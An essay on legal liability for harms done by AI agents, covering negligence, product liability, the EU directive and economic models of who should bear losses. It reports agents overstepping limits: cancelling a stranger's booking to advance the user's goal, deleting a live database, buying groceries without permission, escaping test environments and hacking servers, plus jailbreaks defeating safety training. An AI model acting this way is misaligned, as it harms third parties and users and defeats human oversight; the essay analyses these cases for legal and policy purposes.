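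A claimant would have plenty of evidence that the general risk was known. *Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, connects technical research on autonomous, complex and adaptive systems with categories of foreseeable harm. ASD, the Australian cyber security agency, said in response to the gym case that its guidance warns of agents finding shortcuts or loopholes. But a warning helps prove what the provider should have known only if it was available before the agent acted on 30 April.

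*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that developers cannot plausibly predict great benefits from AI while claiming that its harms are impossible to predict, especially when several of their chief executives have said it might end the world. That is a good answer to a developer who claims total ignorance, but nobody could have learned from such a general warning that a cancel button needed a safeguard. If the foreseeable risk is that AI may do harm, almost every harm qualifies, and the foreseeability test no longer limits liability. It is more useful to describe the risk as an agent interfering with other people's accounts to remove an obstacle. A provider could have foreseen that without knowing anything about this gym, and could have required the user's approval for such steps.

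Abungu gives a further reason to favour claimants: developers choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to interpret and predict, so they should not benefit from that unpredictability. This argument is strongest when a developer could have built a more predictable agent that worked nearly as well. Otherwise, the developer's only real choice was whether to sell an agent at all, and a claimant in negligence would have to show that selling it was careless. Huberman's *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2020) raises the possibility that some machine-caused harm is not the result of anyone's wrongdoing. Tort law could then leave the loss with the victim.

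Even if courts adopt Lior's reading, they still have to decide who was at fault. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not divide fault among the parties. The gym case supports this objection. If everybody knows that agents take shortcuts, the model developer, the provider, the user and perhaps the booking company could all have foreseen one, so the court would have to look at what each of them did about the risk.

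### When somebody else's act breaks the chain

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later event, called an intervening cause, supersedes its carelessness as the cause of the harm. Such an event is typically a free and deliberate act by another person or an extraordinary natural event. The AI agent's own act is unlikely to qualify, because software is not a person and the provider sold the agent so that it would act. Similarly, a carmaker could hardly argue that a car's acceleration was an intervening cause of a crash. California's 2025 law AB 316 also prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

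A user's act could more plausibly break the chain of causation, but not if the provider should have guarded against that kind of behaviour. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), officers failed to supervise a group of young offenders on an island, and the boys escaped at night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the boys' deliberate wrongdoing did not break the chain, because the officers should have expected it. Andrew's question about moving to the top of the waitlist was far more innocent, and a company selling a booking agent should expect its customers to ask such things.

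*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a harder case, in which a user jailbreaks a model, tricking it into ignoring its safety training. The developer could argue that this breaks the chain of causation. The argument is quite strong if the user defeated a good safeguard in a new way, but much weaker if the trick had circulated online for months and the developer had done nothing about it.

The booking company's missing check is different because the flaw existed before the agent started work. It is better described as another cause of the same harm than as a later event that replaced the provider's carelessness as the cause, so both companies could be liable.

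Yao would have courts use the agent's log to classify the harmful step. They would check whether a chain of smaller goals connects the step to the user's request, whether the step stayed within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent asked before doing anything risky. Yao calls it a "computational frolic" when the agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, by analogy with an employee who goes off on private business. The user is then not vicariously liable, and the developer faces a product liability claim. Cancelling a stranger's booking would not qualify as a frolic, because it was a means to the place that Andrew wanted. Lior rejects the analogy, arguing that AI agents exist only to perform the functions people gave them and so have no private business to pursue.

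### What reasonable care could require

Courts have not yet settled what care a provider of AI agents must take. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which courts would look for specific safeguards in the product instead of judging whether each output was reasonable. Its four parts are confirmation, honesty about uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goal, and logging.

Confirmation would require the agent to describe an act and get the user's approval whenever the act is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Cancelling another member's booking, deleting a live database and agreeing to pay for a sponsorship all clearly qualify. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask permission for some operations, but Yao notes that these checks guard against technical risks. Sending a text message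 is technically trivial even if it promises 24,000 Swiss francs.

Narrow default permissions would reduce how often the agent has to ask. Yao mentions spending caps and restricted environments. A gym-booking agent could also come with a tool that cancels only bookings it made. That would have protected the displaced member despite the flaw in the gym's software, and Andrew would still have had his assistant. Defaults matter because many users never change them and the provider knows better than a new customer which powers the agent needs.

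Yao also wants agents to give their sources and indicate how certain they are when someone may rely on their reports. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the developer responsible for such an error if the product presented the cases as genuine, and the lawyers responsible if it told them to verify each case and they did not. For an agent that takes actions, the equivalent is to report when it has not established whether a step is reversible. Andrew did not learn that the cancellation was permanent until he tried to undo it.

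For agents that run for days or weeks, Yao recommends renewing permissions and checking periodically that the work still serves the user's goal. A single approval at installation does little to control what such an agent does a month later. The provider, or whoever controls the records, would also have to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt that company's case, or require the company to disprove the claim.

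Monitoring after release also matters because reasonable care requires more of a provider as reports come in. The first time an agent cancels a stranger's booking, its provider may honestly say that it never thought of this. After the first complaint it can no longer say so, and if it hosts the agent, it can correct the fault for every customer at once. Victims of later incidents therefore have a better claim than the first victim had.

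No court has tested Yao's proposed standard. Yao concedes that users may start approving everything out of habit and that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm them, so a provider could install every safeguard on the list and still have customers who click "yes" without reading. Customers may also choose an autonomous mode that skips confirmation. In Yao's view, this choice increases the user's share of the fault if it is informed and specific. But a general instruction to send replies without asking would not excuse a product that invents and publishes defamatory claims.

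A court may give more weight to what other companies do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a future standard from NIST, the American standards agency, could become accepted practice. Meeting such a standard would help a provider's defense but wouldn't guarantee a win, because a whole industry can be careless. The court would also weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents.

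### Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for companies that develop general-purpose models, though many scholars would rather replace it with some form of liability without fault. Such models do many jobs and can cause harm in many ways, so Ramakrishnan prefers a general duty of reasonable care to a rule designed for some other activity. Negligence can cover a model that the company never sold, such as one that escapes from an internal test, as happened at OpenAI, or one that is stolen. It can also take account of benefits to the public that the developer cannot charge for. Stricter rules might lead companies to withhold useful capabilities.

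Ramakrishnan qualifies this defence because negligence law leaves some victims without a claim. The defrauded consumer is in what Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". A human fraudster would be liable, but software cannot commit a tort, and its developer owes no duty to prevent the loss. Ramakrishnan would impose a duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The people whose data leaked in the Singapore hypothetical would then have a much better claim, because hacking is a crime. The displaced gym member might too, if cancelling somebody else's booking without permission counts as unlawful access to a computer. Heyneman would gain less, since agreeing to a bad deal is neither a crime nor an intentional tort.

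Carelessness is also hard to prove. A victim sees what the agent did but not how the company tested it, and the cost of finding out may force them to accept a low settlement or drop the claim. Ramakrishnan would therefore allow a jury to infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without expert testimony or other evidence of what the company did wrong. A stronger version would require the company to prove that it was careful.

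This inference would help most when an agent does something that no competent product should do, and less when the step is ambiguous. Andrew had asked to be moved up the list, so a provider might describe the cancellation as an overzealous attempt to obey him. The claimant's best answer is that an agent that cancels a stranger's booking as a "test" fails any sensible expectation of safe performance, whatever its user wanted.

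Ramakrishnan also points out that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, a drawback that better rules of proof cannot remove. If a company tests its agent thoroughly and records that it interferes with other people's accounts, the next incident becomes foreseeable and the record becomes the claimant's best evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that government or independent experts should check developers' safety work beforehand.

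### Design defects and warnings

A product liability claim focuses on the agent rather than its maker's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. A design defect affects every copy of the product. The third kind is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

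Courts in many states find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the gym case, the obvious alternative is an agent that asks before cancelling a booking it did not make. The claimant would have to show that this would have prevented the harm without making the product much less useful or much more expensive. The provider could object that customers buy agents to avoid constant questions, but that objection is weak if the agent asks only before interfering with a stranger. Some states also judge a design by how safely an ordinary consumer would expect the product to perform.

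Foreseeability therefore often matters in a design claim, even though product liability has a reputation for being strict. Herbosch would avoid part of the problem by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The claimant would then not need to propose a better design, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that it took care. But someone would still have to show that the data was inadequate and that this led the agent to cancel the booking, which may be difficult with a model trained on much of the internet.

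A failure-to-warn claim suits an injured user better than a stranger. Had Andrew's provider warned him that its agent might exploit flaws in other companies' software, he might have supervised it more closely. The displaced member would never have seen the warning, and could have benefited only if it changed what Andrew did. A warning that the agent "may take unexpected actions" would be too vague for him to know what to look for. If a simple confirmation step would have removed the danger, a court may well decide that the provider should have added that step instead of warning about its absence.

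It is also unclear whether these rules apply to agents. Product liability covers only products, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot go ahead. The parties later settled, so the claims never reached a jury or an appeals court. Even if courts treat agents as products, product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution and usually does not cover purely financial loss.

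### A model built into another company's agent

The company that trained the model may have a further defence. American law protects makers of components from liability for products that other companies build with them, and in the gym case Anthropic's Claude was a component of a larger system. A company that sells a sound electric motor is not liable if somebody installs it in a dangerous saw. The company often cannot know every use of its motor, and requiring every supplier to check every customer's design would be wasteful.

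Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), this protection has two limits. The component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Anthropic would probably benefit from the rule if the model was sound and the fault lay in how the agent used it, for example because the agent's software included a cancel tool with no confirmation step. Its position is weaker if the model itself tends to break into other people's accounts when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic could reply that this tendency is harmless in a chatbot and becomes dangerous only when somebody else connects the model to tools. That reply is less persuasive for a model sold specifically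 to power agents, because Anthropic then expects the connection. Its position is also weaker if it helped the provider design and test the finished agent, or if it sells its own agent and so makes the whole product.

The rule therefore favours model suppliers more than the providers that build agents on their models. Such a provider will often be easier to hold liable, even if most of the harmful behaviour came from training it did not control.

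### The European Union's new directive

The European Union answers several of these questions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must bring into force by the same date.

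The directive defines software as a product, and its explanatory recitals include AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. Someone injured by a defective agent does not have to prove that its provider was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn, and the effects of other products that may be connected to it.

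Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, which nearly settles the dispute over unexpected steps. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider in Europe therefore has a weak defence if it argues that the agent had broad discretion, although the injured person must still establish that the product was defective.

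#### Control after release

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect results from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so almost any company that hosts an agent has it. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes the change as a relaxation of the old rule, which judged a product strictly by its state when it went on the market. An update that substantially modifies a product also counts as a new release, so an agent launched before 9 December might come under the new rules after such an update.

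#### Easier proof

Abungu imagines an agent that controls household devices and switches on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something nearby catches fire and burns the resident. Under the directive, the resident could ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, after showing that the claim is plausible. The court would presume the agent defective if the provider refused, if the agent lacked logging that the law required, or if the resident showed that an obvious malfunction had caused the fire during ordinary use.

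Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The resident would then have to show only that a defect, or its link with the fire, was likely. The recitals mention AI specifically, and the resident would not have to explain how the system worked. The provider can rebut each of these presumptions, for example by using its logs to show that a person had switched on the stove.

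#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A provider can also avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That means the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a provider cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the defect. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a provider that can still update its agent may have to show that the defect stayed undiscoverable long after launch.

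The argument about how to describe the risk arises again here. The provider of the stove agent could say that nobody could have discovered the exact series of instructions that led it to turn on the heat. The resident would answer that the defect was the missing confirmation step, which anybody could have discovered by looking. The resident's description seems more natural, since a product can be unsafe without anyone knowing exactly how it will fail. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may introduce new ones for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them.

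#### Components, open source and contracts

The directive protects model developers less than the American component-parts rule does. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the injured person can claim against both the model developer and the agent's manufacturer. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions the manufacturer gave it. Neither company owes the victim less because a third party contributed to the harm, such as by criminally exploiting a security flaw, though the victim's own carelessness may reduce what they owe.

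The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies in the course of a commercial activity. OpenClaw's creator might be exempt, depending on how he supplies it. A company that builds the software into a commercial agent would be liable for its defects. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive, so terms like Company Y's would not protect it against such a claim.

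#### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only human beings, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Example | Can the victim recover under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Death, bodily injury or medically recognised psychological harm | The resident's burns | Yes |
| Damage to property used privately, or for both private and business purposes | The resident's kitchen | Yes |
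| Damage to property used only for business | A restaurant's kitchen | No |
| Destruction of private data | Deleted family photographs | Yes, if the loss costs the victim money, as when recovery is expensive |
| Destruction of data used for work, even partly | The PocketOS database | No |
| Purely financial loss | Heyneman's payment in Davos | No |
| A privacy breach or discrimination | The data leak in the Singapore hypothetical | Not on that ground alone |

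These limits exclude most of the harm that agents are known to have done in 2026. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, so they could not claim. The software maintainer could claim only if the attack had caused a medically recognised psychological injury, and the member who lost a gym place suffered no harm that the directive covers. All of them could still use other laws, including national negligence law and, where personal data leaked, data protection law. But a business that loses money because its agent paid the wrong supplier cannot recover it under Europe's new rules, and will usually have to rely on its contract with the provider.

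## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

After a loss, courts mostly ask who broke a promise, gave the orders or was careless, while economists who study liability ask how the law can prevent future losses. They argue that the law should put a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because someone who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea of the least-cost avoider. Gabison and Xian, who apply it to AI agents, think it favours holding the provider liable, since users often cannot find or repair an agent's defects. But a user can sometimes prevent the harm without repairing anything. PocketOS, for example, could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, even though it could not have retrained the model that deleted its database.

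### When a precaution is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand gave courts a formula for deciding whether someone was careless to omit a precaution. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours.

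Few precautions prevent every accident, so economists compare the cost of each one with the harm it would prevent. A lock that halves an expected loss of $100 is worth buying for $30 but not for $60. The comparison is harder when two people could each prevent the same accident, because each precaution may be worth its cost on its own, yet paying for both may be a waste.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each time a company gives its agent a certain task, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a $50,000 loss, so the expected harm is $50 per run. The company can review the agent's work, and the provider can build in a safeguard that blocks suspicious steps.

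| How the company uses the agent | Precaution | Cost per run | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| It approves each step | User's review | $5 | $40 (80%) |
| It approves each step | Provider's safeguard | $10 | $15 (30%) |
| It sets only the outcome | User's review | $60 | $25 (50%) |
| It sets only the outcome | Provider's safeguard | $4 | $30 (60%) |

When the company approves each step, its review is the better precaution. The safeguard would also be worth having if nobody reviewed anything, because it costs $10 and would prevent $15 of expected harm. But the review leaves only $10 of expected harm, and if the safeguard prevents 30 per cent of that, it saves $3, which is less than it costs. The cheapest arrangement is therefore review alone, which costs a total of $15 per run, made up of $5 for the review and $10 of remaining harm.

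When the company sets only the outcome, review costs more than the expected harm, so a company that skips it is not careless under the Hand formula. The provider can now prevent $30 of harm by spending $4, and would be careless not to. The total cost is $24, made up of the $4 safeguard and $20 of harm that nobody can prevent at a reasonable price.

The figures could plausibly move this way for two reasons. Approving one proposed payment might take a minute, while reconstructing a run of several hundred steps could take an hour. A provider's safeguard can also become more useful when the agent has more freedom. If the user dictated a strange step, the provider can't easily tell whether it is a mistake, and blocking it may stop the work. An agent that chose the step itself can look for another way to do the task.

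The example supports Pillsbury's conclusion that broad discretion should move risk to the provider, but only because review and the safeguard are the only precautions in it. Suppose the company could also spend $2 per run to give the agent an account holding no more than $1,000. The expected harm would fall from $50 to $1, and the company would again be the least-cost avoider, even though the agent was still completely free to choose its steps. The company would not have this option if the task required access to $50,000.

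### How well users supervise agents

The example assumes that a user who approves each step prevents 80 per cent of the harm. Real users may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

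If users in the invented example prevented only 13.6 per cent of the harm, their $5 review would save $6.80. If they prevented 5 per cent, it would save $2.50 and would not be worth doing, even though they approved every step.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it was making its own automated check the default in place of users' approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them, so they may have read less carefully than developers protecting their own company's data. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they may supervise a few important decisions better than a long series of small ones.

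Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

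An attentive user can see a dangerous command, but mistakes in finished work can be harder to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults that passed all the automatic checks they could run. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skill seemed to matter, as self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of these faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

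The programmers were also more alert right after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came directly after such a failure, but only one of eleven when the agent had done a task correctly in between. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The five-minute difference includes the time spent making the repair, so it does not measure review time alone.

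Both experiments tested fairly short periods of supervision. The evidence on longer runs is more about what users do than about how much harm they prevent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time. Experienced users approved more actions automatically, but they also interrupted the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this to mean that oversight changes form as people gain experience, instead of disappearing. That may be right, but we can't tell from the number of interruptions how many harmful steps users let through.

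#### Who determines the cost of review

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents becomes harder with practice, because people who delegate a task gradually lose the skill and attention they need to check it. They also object that users bear almost all the burden of oversight even though developers design the oversight tools.

If they are right, the $60 cost of review in the example depends partly on the provider. A provider could lower that cost by highlighting irreversible steps, showing the agent's plan before it starts, or making a long run easier to follow. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents a free interface for watching and steering several agents, and a small user study suggests it helps people see what their agents are doing. The provider may therefore be the least-cost avoider even when human review is the best precaution,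 if it can make that review cheap enough to be worthwhile.

Users keep some responsibility. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, where the expected harm can justify the effort of a review. But if a provider advertises its automated check as better than its customers' approval, it will find it harder to argue, after a routine task goes wrong, that the customer should have approved every step.

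### Who should bear the remaining $20

After the provider installs the $4 safeguard, a $50,000 loss still occurs in the example once every 2,500 runs, on average. Nobody has been careless, so under a pure negligence rule the victim bears this residual loss. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a much smaller loss that got past a safeguard. OpenAI had designed its Operator agent not to buy anything without express permission, but in February 2025 the agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged it into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. No amount of testing would have reduced the risk to zero, though OpenAI arguably should have tested the safeguard better.

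In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A careful driver who drives twice as far will have roughly twice as many accidents, yet no court would call the extra journeys negligent. A court can ask whether a company checked its agent's work, but it is unlikely to decide that the company should have run the agent 1,000 times instead of 10,000. It would also struggle to say whether the provider should have spent another $5 million on safety research. Only the person who bears the residual loss has a financial reason to get such decisions right, because everyone else can avoid liability by being careful.

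Whoever bears the $20 will therefore have a reason to make better decisions. Customers will think harder about how often to delegate, while the provider will invest more in research. The provider can also pass the cost on to customers by adding $24 to the price of each open-ended run. Approving each step costs a customer $15 in total, so setting only the outcome would then make sense if it saves at least $9 of other work.

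Without a charge for each run, the customer would pay nothing to leave everything to the agent, but approving every step would take $5 of its own time. It would choose the open-ended run even if that saved no other work, and the total cost would rise from $15 to $24.

#### Careful customers and reckless ones

Another problem is that careful customers subsidize reckless ones if the provider pays for all losses and charges everyone the same price. Suppose 100 customers use their agents equally often. Ninety restrict their agents' permissions, leaving $20 of expected harm per run, and ten connect their agents to everything they own, leaving $200. The provider must add $38 to the price of each run to cover the losses. Careful customers then pay $18 more than their expected harm, and reckless ones pay $162 less. The reckless customers also have no financial reason to restrict permissions, which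 takes effort, because the provider pays for the harm. Economists call this weakened incentive moral hazard. If careful customers leave because of the price, the average loss rises and the provider has to charge those who remain even more.

Users differ in the permissions they grant. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off completely.

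A provider could charge more for broad permissions, refuse to cover losses from reckless ones, or leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss. The first two work only if the provider can see which permissions its customers have granted. A company that sells software for customers to run on their own computers may not find out what they granted until something has gone wrong.

### Two economic models

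#### Users who harm strangers

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, argue that when someone using a product injures a third party, the manufacturer's liability should depend on whether the user can afford to pay for the harm. If the user can, the manufacturer should not be liable. Users who expect to pay in full have good reason to take care and to buy a safer product, which gives manufacturers an incentive to make one. This reasoning assumes that buyers can recognise a safer product and will pay extra for it.

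Poorer users have less incentive to prevent harm. If the customer in the invented example has only $5,000, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 per run instead of $50. A review that prevents 80 per cent of the harm would save it $4 and cost $5. The customer will skip the review, although reviewing would save $40 in total, because most of that saving would go to other people.

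For customers like this, Hay and Spier recommend that the user pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the shortfall, which is $45,000 in the example. The manufacturer then has a reason to make the product safer, and its price reflects the losses its customers cannot cover. But the recommendation holds only if the customers are much alike. If the people who want the product most are also the most likely to cause harm, charging everyone the same price leads to the wrong number of sales. The provider with ten reckless customers has the same problem.

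If this approach were applied to AI agents, a wealthy bank would pay for the harm its agent does to strangers. The provider would mainly have to cover the shortfall for consumers like Alice, who could never compensate everyone whose data leaked.

#### Robots and careful operators

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes that the manufacturer pay for the harm when the operator and the victim were both careful, even if the operator is rich or no one can show that the robot was defective. A careless operator would pay if the victim was careful, and a careless victim would bear their own loss if the operator was careful. If both were careless, existing negligence rules would determine who pays.

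In their model, the expected harm is (w × z ÷ r) × p × L, where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how active potential victims are, and r is what the manufacturer spends, including on safety research. The probability p falls as the operator and the victim take more care, and L is the loss from an accident. Operators take proper care because they pay nothing if they do and may owe the whole loss if they don't. Victims also take care. The manufacturer then has to pay for its research and all the expected harm, so it increases r until another dollar of research reduces the expected harm by one dollar. That amount of spending is also best for society.

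Operators would still use the robot too much, because a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that extra use causes. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer charge a fee for each use equal to the expected harm. In the invented example, the fee would be $20, the expected harm that remains after the safeguard.

Another option is to make operators bear the residual loss and expect them to demand safer robots. Guerra and colleagues think this would work less well, because a manufacturer can count how often a customer uses its product more easily than a customer can judge how safe the product is. This is their main disagreement with Hay and Spier. If businesses can compare the safety records of rival agents before buying, the case for making wealthy customers pay becomes much stronger.

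Their rule would also encourage manufacturers to keep detailed records, since a manufacturer could avoid paying by proving that the operator had been careless. These records might help courts establish what happened, but a provider that controls the logs would have a financial interest in making its customer look careless.

The model only partly fits AI agents. It covers robots over which a human has some control, even if the human only maintains them or responds to warnings. Most AI agents qualify, because users set their goals and can usually stop them. For a robot that nobody supervises, Guerra and colleagues say their rule would become strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. They also treat the manufacturer as a single company, so their model doesn't show how the developer of an AI model and a separate provider should divide the damages.

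The model also assumes, generously, that the market is perfectly competitive and that courts know exactly how much care to require. For an agent, courts would have to agree on which permissions are reckless and how often a user should check a long run. Guerra and colleagues also set aside cases in which the operator is the victim, so the model does not settle who should pay Heyneman's bill in Davos. They acknowledged in 2021 that they could offer only theoretical conjectures, because no legal system used their rule.

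### Reallocating the risk by contract

The economist Ronald Coase gave a reason to think it might not matter whom the law makes liable. If two people can bargain easily and both understand the risk, they can agree on the cheapest precaution whoever is liable at the start. Suppose the law makes the customer bear every loss from an open-ended run. The customer will pay $10 for a safeguard that saves it $30, and the provider will sell it at that price because it costs only $4 to supply. If the law makes the provider liable instead, the provider will install the safeguard and raise its price. Either way, the provider installs the safeguard and the total cost is $24.

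Gabison and Xian see a practical advantage in leaving liability to contracts, because the parties can tailor the terms to how each customer will use the agent. They add that courts and legislators must first clarify who would be liable without a contract.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes letting AI systems negotiate these contracts. The provider's system might offer a florist generous protection and a hospital much less, based on the risk calculated for each. Because each customer could pay a different price, careful customers would subsidize reckless ones less. AI companies would receive protection from tort claims in return for using such contracts. The proposal is not presented as a way to deal with catastrophes.

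Coase's conclusion depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI agents. Most obviously, as a reader of Hyperdimensional objected, an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. The proposed contracts could include compensation for strangers, but the provider and its customer would negotiate the amount between themselves, and both would save money by keeping it low.

Consumers also have almost no power to change the terms of the software they use. This matters less if they understand the risk, because even a dominant provider can profit from selling them a safeguard that costs $4 to provide and is worth $30 to them. But negotiating also costs money, and nobody would pay a lawyer to argue over $20, so most people will accept standard terms that suit the provider, including any liability cap.

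A more serious problem is that customers may misjudge the risk. If a customer believes the chance of the $50,000 loss is 0.01 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent, the safeguard will seem to save only $3. The customer will refuse to pay $4 for it, and the provider will have no reason to install it. Such mistakes may be common, judging by the programmers who confidently approved faulty code. Since no provider can warn of everything an unpredictable agent might do, Herbosch would make developers of highly complex systems strictly liable to the businesses that use them, and reduce the compensation if the business was careless.

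A contract also can't move a loss to someone who has no money to pay it. This limits the case for making providers liable, because many of them are small companies. Suppose a provider with $1 million in assets sells an agent to 1,000 businesses, and one faulty update costs each of them $50,000. The provider owes $50 million and goes bankrupt. Since it could never lose more than $1 million, it had too little reason to test the update, whatever its contracts promised. Statutes that impose liability without fault have the same weakness unless they ensure that the defendant can pay.

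### What data would settle the question

To test whether real agents resemble the example, researchers would need to give the same tasks to three groups of users. One group would approve every step, another would approve only a plan, and the last would set the outcome and rely on the provider's safeguards. They could then compare how long each group spent supervising and how much harm each group prevented. They should also vary the agents' permissions, because a spending limit might prevent more harm than either users or the provider's safeguards.

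The cost of a safeguard includes the cost of wrongly blocking safe actions. At Gusto, a company that uses Anthropic's automated check, about a tenth of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, but this figure doesn't distinguish justified blocks from mistakes. If each false alarm takes an hour of the customer's time, a safeguard that seems to cost $4 might cost $40.

The probability of a serious loss is harder to measure. If it is 0.1 per cent, researchers would need about 100,000 runs to observe 100 losses. Anthropic and Dissanayake's team avoided this problem by planting dangerous commands and faults. This lets them measure how many errors people catch, but not how often agents make them in ordinary work. To measure that, someone would have to combine the providers' records of what their agents did with the customers' records of what went wrong and how much it cost.

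## Strict liability and laws that assign the loss in advance

In the Singapore hypothetical, the assistant could have hacked into cloud company Z's servers even if everyone involved had taken care. The people whose data leaked would then lose a negligence claim, and they might also fail to prove a defect if no reasonable alternative design would have stopped the hack. Ordinary liability rules would then leave the loss with the victims, who had the least to do with causing it. To shift the loss to someone else, a court or legislature would have to adopt a rule that does not depend on fault.

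### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The victims in the hypothetical could have sued a human assistant who broke into Z's servers, so they are worse off only because Alice used a program instead of a person.

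Weil warns that nobody may be liable, but often somebody will be. If Company Y had skimped on testing, the victims might win in negligence, and Ramakrishnan's proposed duty not to release agents that commit crimes would improve their chances. But a company would breach that duty, too, only if it had been careless. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes that would make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks.

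Some old law already holds people liable for harm even when they were careful. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held the reservoir's owner liable although he had not been careless himself. The rule covers landowners who bring something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes. Some members of IMDA's group found this a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others hesitated to call an agent a dangerous thing. The analogy fits the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from a test environment, much better than it fits the gym case, in which the agent was working where its user had put it.

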